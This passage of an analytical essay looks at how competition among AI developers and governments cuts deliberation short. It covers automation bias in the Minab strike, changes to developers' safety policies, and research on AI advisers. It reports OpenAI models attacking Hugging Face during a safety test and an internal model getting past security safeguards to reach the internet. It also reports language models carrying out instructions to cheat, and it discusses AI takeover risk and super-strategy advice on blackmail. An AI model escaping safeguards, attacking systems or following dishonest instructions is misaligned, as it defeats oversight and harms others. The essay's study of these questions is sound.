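AI's part in the strike is much less certain. In March, officials told the New York Times that human error was the likely cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the early speculation about AI wrong. A later Bloomberg investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), suggests that AI played a larger part. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site for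 attack on the first day, and that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

These accounts are compatible, because people could have made the decision while relying on a system that repeated an old mistake and made it seem more credible. Researchers call such excessive trust in a machine's output automation bias. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House warned that it could turn human approval of targets into a formality.

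The deaths in Minab are harder to attribute to haste. Reviewers might have approved the same target after another hour with the same incomplete records. A specialist team might have caught the mistake without slowing the campaign much, and software that could search both computer systems might have found the analyst's note in seconds. Central Command seems to have drawn a similar lesson. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), it has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. To isolate the effect of time, an experiment would have to give reviewers the same records and the same AI recommendations, some of them wrong, and vary only how long they had to decide.

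Haste can cause such disasters without any AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Better information at the right moment might have saved those passengers, but there is little sign so far that AI has made targeting safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can make the same errors faster if it merely copies how a military already works. He also said that militaries rarely ask for tools designed to prevent civilian harm, so developers do not supply them.

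We may learn more about reflection from the war as a whole than from the strike on the school. Feldstein told O'Connor that the targeting systems are meant to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that they do not address whether hitting more targets faster brings a country closer to winning. He thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that American forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets, but the conflict was still going on in late November. AI had greatly shortened the work of deciding what to hit next, but had not given the same help with deciding what the strikes were supposed to achieve. An adviser could have worked on that question too, but a commander who is trying to act faster than his enemy has little reason to ask it, because the answer will not help him with the next strike.

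### Letting AI decide

When human review is the slowest step, competitors are tempted to remove it. Suppose an AI takes a minute to reach a decision and a person takes an hour to check it. An actor that checks every decision needs 61 times as long as one that checks none. If the AI improves to one second per decision, the careful actor needs about 3,600 times as long, although its reviewers are no slower than before. Hiring more reviewers would let it get through more decisions, but each decision would still wait an hour.

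Redwood Research expects that actors who avoid deferring to AI will become increasingly uncompetitive. Deferring here means letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic choices. The systems could still ask people for advice, but at some point asking might take too long. Redwood says a rushed handover would carry huge risks, and it would much rather gain more time for safety work. If nobody can get that time, it thinks the best remaining strategy is probably to defer to AI only slightly above the minimum necessary capability. It roughly estimates that such systems, if people prepared them well, would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead.

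Redwood Research would hand some decisions to AI systems, but it wants people to keep control of long-term ones that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with resources in space. It also wants the AI systems to remain corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from a designated group of people or a human institution. This division of decisions makes sense because people rarely have to settle long-term questions about values quickly.

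Competition makes the division harder to maintain. If a rival is about to launch probes towards the nearest stars, a country must quickly decide whether to launch first. This is a strategic decision, but it is also a decision about how to use resources in space, which the essay reserves for people. An AI system told to keep its country ahead and to leave such decisions to people could not fully do both.

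Someone also has to choose which decisions humans review, and speed creates pressure to let AI do that too. A military could send doubtful targets to human specialists and let software handle the clear ones. But in Minab, the records labelled the school as a military facility. It might have looked like a clear case, and under this rule it could have bypassed the specialists who might have noticed the mistake.

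Whether delegating to AI counts as acting on reflection depends partly on what people have settled beforehand. A government that has worked out what it wants, explained this to its AI systems and kept the power to overrule them is acting on its own reflection, even if it never sees most of their decisions. A government that hands over control because it has no time to form a view is not, even if its AI has reflected at length.

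People who care only about results may not mind if AI does the deliberating. A competent and honest AI might reach in two months the conclusion that humanity would have reached in ten years, and the world would benefit from having it early. Others believe that people should shape their future for reasons they themselves understand and accept, so for them a correct conclusion would not be enough if nobody had time to consider it. But even people who care only about results would want to know that the AI's conclusion was right, and they could not fully check it without much of the deliberation they had skipped. They can do that work later and change course if the decision is reversible, but they probably cannot if it has given whoever launched first a claim on another star system that is secure against rivals.

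## Have rivals made developers and governments cut deliberation short?

Companies don't publish the moral questions they dropped to keep up with rivals, so this section uses the record of what AI developers promised about safety, how long they tested their models and when they held them back. This evidence probably makes developers look more thoughtful than they are, because an unsafe model can hurt its maker in ways that mistaken values might not. If a company won't pause for safety while a rival continues, it is unlikely to pause to consider what its AI should be for.

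### Promises about careless rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on when it may train and release more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. The only exception concerning rivals let Anthropic loosen its rules, after consulting governments, if a rogue state or another clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

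By October 2024, an ordinary competitor could be enough for Anthropic to lower its safeguards. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), if another developer passed or was about to pass a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own, since doing so would add little to the existing risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic kept this clause in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

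OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a promise to help a careful rival that gets close to artificial general intelligence first. In April 2025, the company added its own clause about competitors to its safety framework. The December 2023 beta version had set limits according to the risk scores of OpenAI's own models. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". In May 2026, OpenAI still described this framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

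The conditions on harm are weaker than they sound. Once a dangerous system is on the market, a second one of the same kind may add little risk, so OpenAI could meet the overall-harm requirement fairly easily. A developer that stays slightly more careful than its least careful rival can still become less careful as that rival does.

Google DeepMind's wording is the vaguest of the three. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, released that February, Google DeepMind (2025) argued that some safeguards lose much of their value unless the whole industry applies them, and that its own adoption of them "may depend" on what others did. The company has revised the framework twice since. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 revision, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Outsiders would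 therefore struggle to tell whether Google DeepMind had relaxed a safeguard because of a rival.

Anthropic made the largest change on February 24, 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to following the recommendations alone. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the rest went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

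The remaining promises depend on what competitors do. They apply to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that have plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

| | Close rivals all have strong safeguards | At least one close rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic clearly leads** | Does not arise, as there are no close rivals | Does not arise; Anthropic delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
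| **Rivals are close** | Anthropic delays until its safeguards match or exceed theirs | No promise to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing |

Since 2023, Anthropic has gone from promising a pause with named exceptions to promising a delay only in named cases. Those cases do not include close competition with a careless rival, which is the case that matters most for the objection.

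The race models support roughly this approach, but a company has to know which case applies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell, and rivals have good reasons to keep their internal models and security arrangements secret.

The company has given several reasons for the change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security requirements that no company could meet alone. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

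These answers are compatible, but only some are about rivals. Anthropic also wrote, in the July version, that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the pledge in anticipation of a careless rival rather than in response to one.

### Time for testing

The best-known evidence of shortened deliberation is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, instead of the months they once had. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some testers of the reasoning model o3 had less than a week. One tester told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted models out faster because demand for them had grown, a commercial motive that would exist to some extent without any rival.

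OpenAI responded that it had become more efficient. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes a growing reliance on automated evaluations to speed up product development, though OpenAI said it had not abandoned human-led testing. If software can run overnight the tests that used to take a team a month, a week of testing in 2025 might reveal more than a month did in 2023, but it might also miss problems that nobody thought to automate a test for. To find out, a second team could spend six months testing a model that had already passed the short tests, then count the serious problems that only they found.

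The documented changes at Anthropic are mixed evidence. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to test often instead of testing well, though the longer interval sounds less cautious. Its July 2026 policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on risk reports that need external review.

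An extensive study of biological risk that Anthropic backed is more telling than any of these schedules. Anthropic wanted to find out whether its models could help somebody make a biological weapon, so the study took place in a wet lab, where people work with real materials. The results were ambiguous. Anthropic also wrote that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Nobody shortened this study, but it could no longer answer the question about the newest models, so deliberation can fall behind even when everyone takes all the time they need.

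### Doubts inside the companies

Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which Axios published on November 24. According to these people, many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

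An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

The anonymous sources describe a good deal of deliberation, and their account does not establish that either company overruled its staff because of a rival. One option under debate, keeping the best models for internal use, would relieve competitive pressure less than it seems. A company that did this would lose revenue but could still keep up with rivals by using its best model to build the next one.

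### When developers slowed down anyway

Anthropic had a chatbot ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race, according to a later profile in TIME. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic lost the chance to be first.

Four years later OpenAI made a similar choice. In late September 2026 it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent at completing tasks but needed better safeguards against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

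OpenAI had also begun to interrupt training, which puts its competitive position at risk as well as its revenue. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, the company connected its slowdown to early signs that an upcoming model had dangerous hacking abilities, and to an incident in which its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety test. In *OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, on its newest models meant for deployment. Some of the work resumed after two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold. Liu also reports that new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work it monitored.

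OpenAI's pause shows that a company does not always have to keep going when it is behind. Its revenue for the second quarter was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and Liu reports that some investors were disappointed. Not every rival joined the pause. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasts it with the position of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who argued that the real danger was a few companies controlling AI.

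OpenAI stopped training again in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Around the same time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with staff whether rival companies might agree to a voluntary pause (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Because both of OpenAI's training pauses followed alarming events, they are decent evidence that fear can outweigh competitive pressure for a few weeks, but rather poor evidence that reflection can do the same.

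Anthropic's delay is a better case, because the company says no incident prompted it. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks. The company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned settings that a thief would need to copy it. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company had separately paused some releases and limited its own staff's use of one frontier model.

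Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is a substantial delay if Amodei is right about the size of the leads. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

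Investors did not seem to mind when Anthropic, which had just become a public company, paused the release of its next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have read the delay as a sign of how powerful the next model would be. Still, the rise counts against the claim that shareholders punish any company that slows down.

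Outsiders cannot easily check how much the delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Chinese readers had raised a similar suspicion about OpenAI in August, that a safety pause might become the standard way to explain a disappointing training run. Another commenter replied that faking a pause would be a foolish risk for Anthropic, since an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic has since let in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, who are better placed to answer the question than online commenters.

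Six weeks is short, even if the slowdown was fully genuine. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued, much as Kokotajlo does, that America's lead is too short to make the risks very small without an agreement. Amodei, whose company slowed down voluntarily, still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

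### Governments and the fear of falling behind

Governments have been more open than companies about preferring speed. In January 2026, seven weeks before the war with Iran, the US Department of Defense issued an AI strategy that describes military AI as a race. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also asked it to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, a judgment that applies to every model, including those not yet built.

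China's State Council took a similar view of the competition in its 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan called AI a new focus of international rivalry, urged the country to gain a first-mover advantage, and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for laws, ethical norms and safety supervision. But it is a much older document, and a civilian one, so the comparison doesn't show that Beijing is the more careful of the two. Strategies also only state what governments intend, so finding out whether either government has cut a particular review short would require the review schedules.

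The American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb is better documented, because historians have studied the papers for decades. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In late October the General Advisory Committee, the Atomic Energy Commission's panel of scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, considered whether the United States should respond with a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Every member present advised against it.

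The committee had considered Soviet competition. Most members wrote that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building a hydrogen bomb, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought other countries could probably detect a test, so the pledge might work even without inspections.

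President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950. By later accounts, his final meeting with his advisers lasted about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and concluded that the United States had no choice. His government had not first tried to get other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

Truman had time to deliberate. He had the scientists' advice for three months, and a majority of the Atomic Energy Commission had supported it. The rivalry changed which question seemed to matter. Once the test was whether the Soviet Union could build the weapon, arguments about what it was for carried little weight. This is close to what the objection predicts for AI advisers, though it is not a pure case. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the bomb, and Truman may simply have found their advice better. Soviet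 physicists had also been working on a design since 1948, so American restraint alone might well have left the Soviet Union as the only country with the weapon. Nobody can now find out whether a pledge would have stopped both countries.

### Rehearsing the race

Simulation games let researchers watch such decisions more than once. In *Intelligence Rising*, players play leaders of governments and AI companies. They choose how to invest in technology and safety and whether to act openly or in secret, and facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years.

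Races recurred and made the simulated world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but found it difficult to keep them intact. Good endings usually required cooperation between teams that had strong incentives to compete.

These are facilitators' observations of recurring themes, so they can't be used to estimate how often players would race in general. The designers also chose the technologies and rewards, which created much of the temptation to race. Players risk nothing by losing and may race because it makes the game more exciting. Games also compress years into hours, so it is hard to tell whether players who act hastily are responding to their rivals or to the limited playing time. A useful variation would give some groups an AI adviser and a week between turns, then compare their choices with those of groups that played straight through.

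### Cause or excuse?

Competition could have caused all these changes, or it could have given companies a respectable reason to do what they already wanted to do. The clearest sign of a real effect is the difference between two waiting periods in Amodei's November proposals. He suggests that the law require every developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic, acting alone, will try 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter as long. He presents the 14 days as an experiment and a first step, so practical reasons may explain part of the gap, but fear of falling behind is the obvious explanation for the rest.

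His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, fits this reading. In it, he committed Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but left limits on the pace of progress to be coordinated, first between companies and then between countries. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for alignment "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and give society more time for public deliberation. A company that used rivals only as an excuse would have little reason to ask for rules that would remove the excuse. It might still ask if it expected Congress to refuse, or expected the rules to hurt its rivals more than itself.

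Other parts of the record look more like convenience than competitive pressure. In May 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards for its more dangerous models, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for those models so that it no longer had to defend against sophisticated insiders. It explained that these threats did not warrant that protection and did not mention rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not.

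Some developers value competition rather than seeing it as something forced on them. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The essay also proposes limits on superintelligence. People who hold these views may not want competitive pressure to disappear completely.

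The timing of the slowdowns also does not show whether competition had kept developers from being careful. If it had, they should slow down as their rivals fall behind, and Chinese models did seem to be falling behind by late November. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that American companies were less worried about China because they had made their models harder to copy. But the summer's security incidents came first, and they would have frightened the companies whatever China was doing.

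Internal schedules would be much better evidence. If a company shortened its tests whenever a competitor announced a launch, and lengthened them again when the competitor delayed, then rivalry was causing the cuts. If the tests got shorter at the same rate regardless, rivalry was probably an excuse, or at most a minor cause. A law that imposed the same waiting period on everyone would also provide evidence, since a developer that cut deliberation only because of its rivals should accept the rule without asking for exemptions.

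Anthropic has also promised that if it builds a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In that situation, it could not cite competition as a reason to go ahead without such a case.

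## What happens when careful and careless actors have the same advisers?

A careful government might be able to take some time to reflect without falling behind if it had excellent AI advisers and its rivals had none. But it probably won't have them to itself for long. Models that anyone can download are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so a careless rival could soon be running an adviser nearly as good. That adviser would make the rival better at whatever it was already trying to do. If the adviser is honest, it would also give the rival the same warnings it gives everyone else.

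### Help with whatever the user wants

In the earlier example, a digital worker is profitable but probably suffers. A careful government asks its adviser about the suffering and drops the project, while a careless one asks how to build the workers more cheaply, gets an equally good answer, and gains a competitive advantage.

Equal help can also widen an existing gap. In the earlier comparison of two economies, the careful one produced about 5% of their combined output after a decade. If AI advice had doubled both growth rates, its share would have been less than 2%.

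Advice would narrow the gap between careful and careless actors if it made caution less of a competitive disadvantage. For example, an adviser might design a digital worker that is just as productive and almost certainly doesn't suffer. The careful government would then lose nothing by insisting on it, though nobody knows how often such solutions exist.

Some kinds of help are more useful to people with fewer scruples. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "super-strategy" for AI advice on gaining power that is better than any team of human strategists could give. An AI this capable could work out how to play rivals off against one another, find loopholes in the rules, and set up situations in which other people cooperate with a plan that mainly benefits the AI's user. It could test thousands of strategies in simulation and search huge amounts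 of data for compromising information. A government that refuses to blackmail anyone gets nothing from advice on how to do it, though it would still want advice on how to resist blackmail.

Access is also unlikely to be equal. Good advice takes computing power, and a ministry that can run 10,000 copies of a model for a month will examine far more plans than one that can run only ten. AI companies can consult their strongest models before anyone else can. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave open whether superintelligent help will reach only a few company leaders or nearly everyone. Careful actors may have budgets as large as those of careless ones, but they have to divide them between pursuing their aims and questioning them.

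Developers could build advisers that refuse to serve a politician's narrow self-interest, or that push users to question their own views. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that early decisions about the character of AI systems could shape later, superintelligent advisers. But a leader who dislikes being questioned can look for a model that questions him less, and his rivals may be using yet another model. Wei Dai pointed out that AI systems might give different people very different answers, and wondered what answers Elon Musk would get about philosophy from Grok, which his company makes.

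### Asking a machine to cheat

People may ask a machine to do things that they would not do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments on this. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls and reported the results. They earned one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2, and so on, which meant they could earn more by lying.

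About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Other participants delegated the reports to a simple program. When they had to specify which number it should report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they chose the data to train it on, about 50% chose honest data. When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them cheat without spelling out how, only about 15% chose full accuracy.

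The researchers then asked people to write instructions in ordinary language, and gave these to human agents and to four language models. In the die-roll task, people did not ask machines to cheat noticeably more often than they asked humans. But the machines complied much more often. In this task and another about declaring taxable income, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

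Warnings against dishonesty made the models cheat less. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting and came at the end of each user's instructions, but a careless user is unlikely to add one there. In a supplementary study, people who saw agents' past reports before choosing one preferred dishonest agents. If leaders choose AI advisers the same way, scrupulous advisers may lose their clients.

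The stakes were tiny, since nobody could earn more than 60 cents from the die rolls. The models are also old (the newest were Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and later ones may refuse more often. The findings about people will probably stay relevant for longer. A minister who would never order his staff to skip a safety review might still tell an AI system to finish before the rival does, and leave it to decide how.

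Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment with a game in which a group must contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. A player who contributes too little may suffer along with everyone else, whereas lying about a die roll doesn't hurt the liar. A race towards dangerous AI is more like the common-fund game, at least for a leader who believes the danger is real.

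### The same warning for everyone

Honest advisers could help leaders find out whether the danger is real. Goldhaber argues in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that they could also help the whole world act on the answer. He assumes that people trust their advisers, and that the advisers deserve this trust because they use reliable methods for finding the truth. He also assumes that the advisers share standards of reasoning, so that each side can rely on the conclusions of the other side's adviser. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would be dangerous, all the advisers would then say so. Everyone would know that everyone else had heard the warning, and that the others knew this too, which game theorists call common knowledge.

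Goldhaber describes how this could work among the public. Most people stand to lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, and their advisers would tell them so. Someone who privately wants AI to slow down may keep quiet as long as she thinks few others agree. Once she learns that most people agree with her, she has less reason to keep quiet, and by speaking up she encourages others. Goldhaber hopes this would spread to a large majority and stop the racing.

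He also describes a version for governments, in which each may be tempted to sabotage its rivals' AI projects before one of them gains a decisive advantage. A misjudgement could lead to catastrophe. If all the governments had excellent strategic advice and knew the others had it too, they would be less likely to misread each other. The advisers could also suggest hardware and institutions that let each government check what the others were doing.

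The hope that good reasoners will agree has some support in mathematics. Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot keep disagreeing about a fact once their opinions are common knowledge. Goldhaber mentions the theorem in a footnote, but he lists shared standards as a separate condition because real advisers won't be perfectly rational. The theorem also covers only beliefs, so two governments could agree about every fact and still want the same asteroid.

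Goldhaber strongly opposes building advisers to argue for a pause, because people would stop trusting them once they learned that somebody had written the conclusion in advance. So the plan works only if the advisers are free to conclude that racing is fine. He also has doubts about the plan, because AI companies have an incentive to make their systems play down catastrophic risks, and any company can advertise its adviser as truthful whether it is or not. He adds that building trustworthy advisers may take much longer than building smarter ones.

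Trust between rivals would be especially hard to establish. If an American company's model produced a very persuasive argument for slowing down, the Chinese government might find its persuasiveness suspicious, since a system designed to mislead China would be persuasive too. The government would be more likely to accept the same conclusion from a model that its own experts had built or examined.

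In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026), Wei Dai offers a related proposal to make AI systems better at high-level strategy, so that they recognise when building their own successors is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. He had previously hoped to make AI better at philosophy, but he thinks strategy may be considerably easier because its aims are clearer and developers already train models in more ordinary kinds of planning.

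Dai wants the AI systems to persuade and assist people instead of refusing to do the research. A company would see refusal as a fault and could probably train it away. One commenter worried that companies might also train models to underestimate the risks of building more capable AI, which would make the advice useless without anybody noticing. Dai warns that the plan could backfire if the AI systems were misaligned, because better strategy would help them take over.

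Strategic competence would also help careless users, since it is much the same skill as super-strategy. An AI that can work out how to get twenty governments to accept a pause can probably also work out how to keep one government out of it. Another commenter hoped, but was far from sure, that cooperative strategies exist that an impartial system could recommend to everybody. Smarter advisers would not be able to find such strategies if none exist.

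### When a warning is enough

Whether a shared warning can stop a race depends on the incentives. In an assurance game, a public recommendation to reflect can be enough, because each government then expects the other to follow it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would still do better by racing (82 versus 75 in the earlier example), and the advisers can calculate that too.

Shared advice might turn the dilemma into an assurance game by making winning without reflection look less valuable. Goldhaber's warning could do this, because an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would endanger the winner as well as the loser. A warning that the winner may have the wrong values is less likely to persuade a government that is satisfied with its own values.

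If the dilemma remains, somebody has to make racing less attractive. Suppose whoever races loses a fixed number of points. With the earlier numbers, the size of the penalty determines how sure each government must be that the other will reflect before it is willing to reflect too.

| Penalty for racing | How sure a government must be that its rival will reflect |
|---|---|
| Less than 7 points | No level of certainty is enough |
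| 10 points | More than 75% |
| 18 points | More than about 8% |
| More than 19 points | It reflects whatever it expects |

Enforcement and shared knowledge can therefore partly replace each other. A penalty of 10 points does not stop a suspicious government from racing, but it might be enough between two governments whose advisers have publicly given them the same advice. Whether anyone could detect racing and impose the penalty is a matter for *What could be agreed, and would it hold?*

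An AI could also do more than advise. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, includes a mediator that players can allow to move for them. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the mediator could reflect for both governments if both delegate to it, and race on behalf of the one that delegates if the other doesn't. A government whose rival has delegated then gets 75 points by delegating too and at most 55 by staying out, so it has no reason to stay out. But each government would have to give the mediator real control over its AI programme, a much bigger step than asking it for advice.

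*CoopEval* also covers repeated games, in which players cooperate because they expect to meet again. Rational players do this only if they don't know which round will be the last. If the winner of an AI race could make its position permanent, both sides might recognise the last round when they reached it.

Some people would reject a pause even with perfect information. A ruler might prefer the destruction of both countries to the enemy's victory. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, his enmity would be above 1, and telling him about the danger would do little to slow him down. Someone who is old or seriously ill might want fast and risky progress because he would die before a careful delay ended. Others make money from risks that fall mostly on the rest of the world. These people could also ask their advisers how to stop an agreement.

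Better coordination can also be dangerous. A few officials who want to seize power have much the same problem as two governments that want to pause: each needs to know the others will go through with it. AI that helps people find partners, settle terms and make binding promises would help both groups. The conspirators might succeed first, since there are fewer of them and they may have better models. Two leading powers could also use such tools to divide the resources of space between themselves before anyone else had a say.

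### What models recommend in simulated crises

Experiments suggest that the language models tested so far are a long way from being the advisers Goldhaber has in mind. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides chose an action without seeing the other's. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and eight involved some concession. In more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight, even when it was losing badly.

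GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. Payne scored each action on a scale where 175 meant nuclear posturing, 850 a threat of strategic nuclear attack, and 1,000 full nuclear war. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically peaked at 175, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it typically peaked at 900 and won six games out of eight.

This is worrying because a race for permanent power would also have a deadline, the moment when one side gets too far ahead for the other to catch up. An adviser that recommended patience for years might recommend something drastic in the final month. But Payne's deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The models also played leaders who were trying to win, and they might behave differently as advisers.

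*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for recommendations in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The researchers varied which country was asking and repeated each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In scenarios about arms control, GLM recommended against cooperating 72% of the time and Gemini 69%, while ERNIE recommended cooperating 59% of the time and GPT 56%. Two rivals who consulted different models could easily get opposite advice about the same treaty.

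Even two rivals with the same model might get different advice. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 65% of the arms-control questions and 43% of the questions about escalating a crisis. Advice also varied by country: averaged across the models, about 31% of recommendations to North Korea were to threaten or use nuclear weapons, compared with 10% of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of these differences may be appropriate because countries have different military doctrines, but a government still could not safely assume that its rival had received the same advice.

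The arms control results were more encouraging when the researchers repeated a sample of the questions and let the models reject all the listed options. Of the 24 answers, 14 rejected them all, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. That is sensible advice in an assurance game, but the main experiment had not offered it as an option. The models may therefore be more willing to cooperate than its results suggest.

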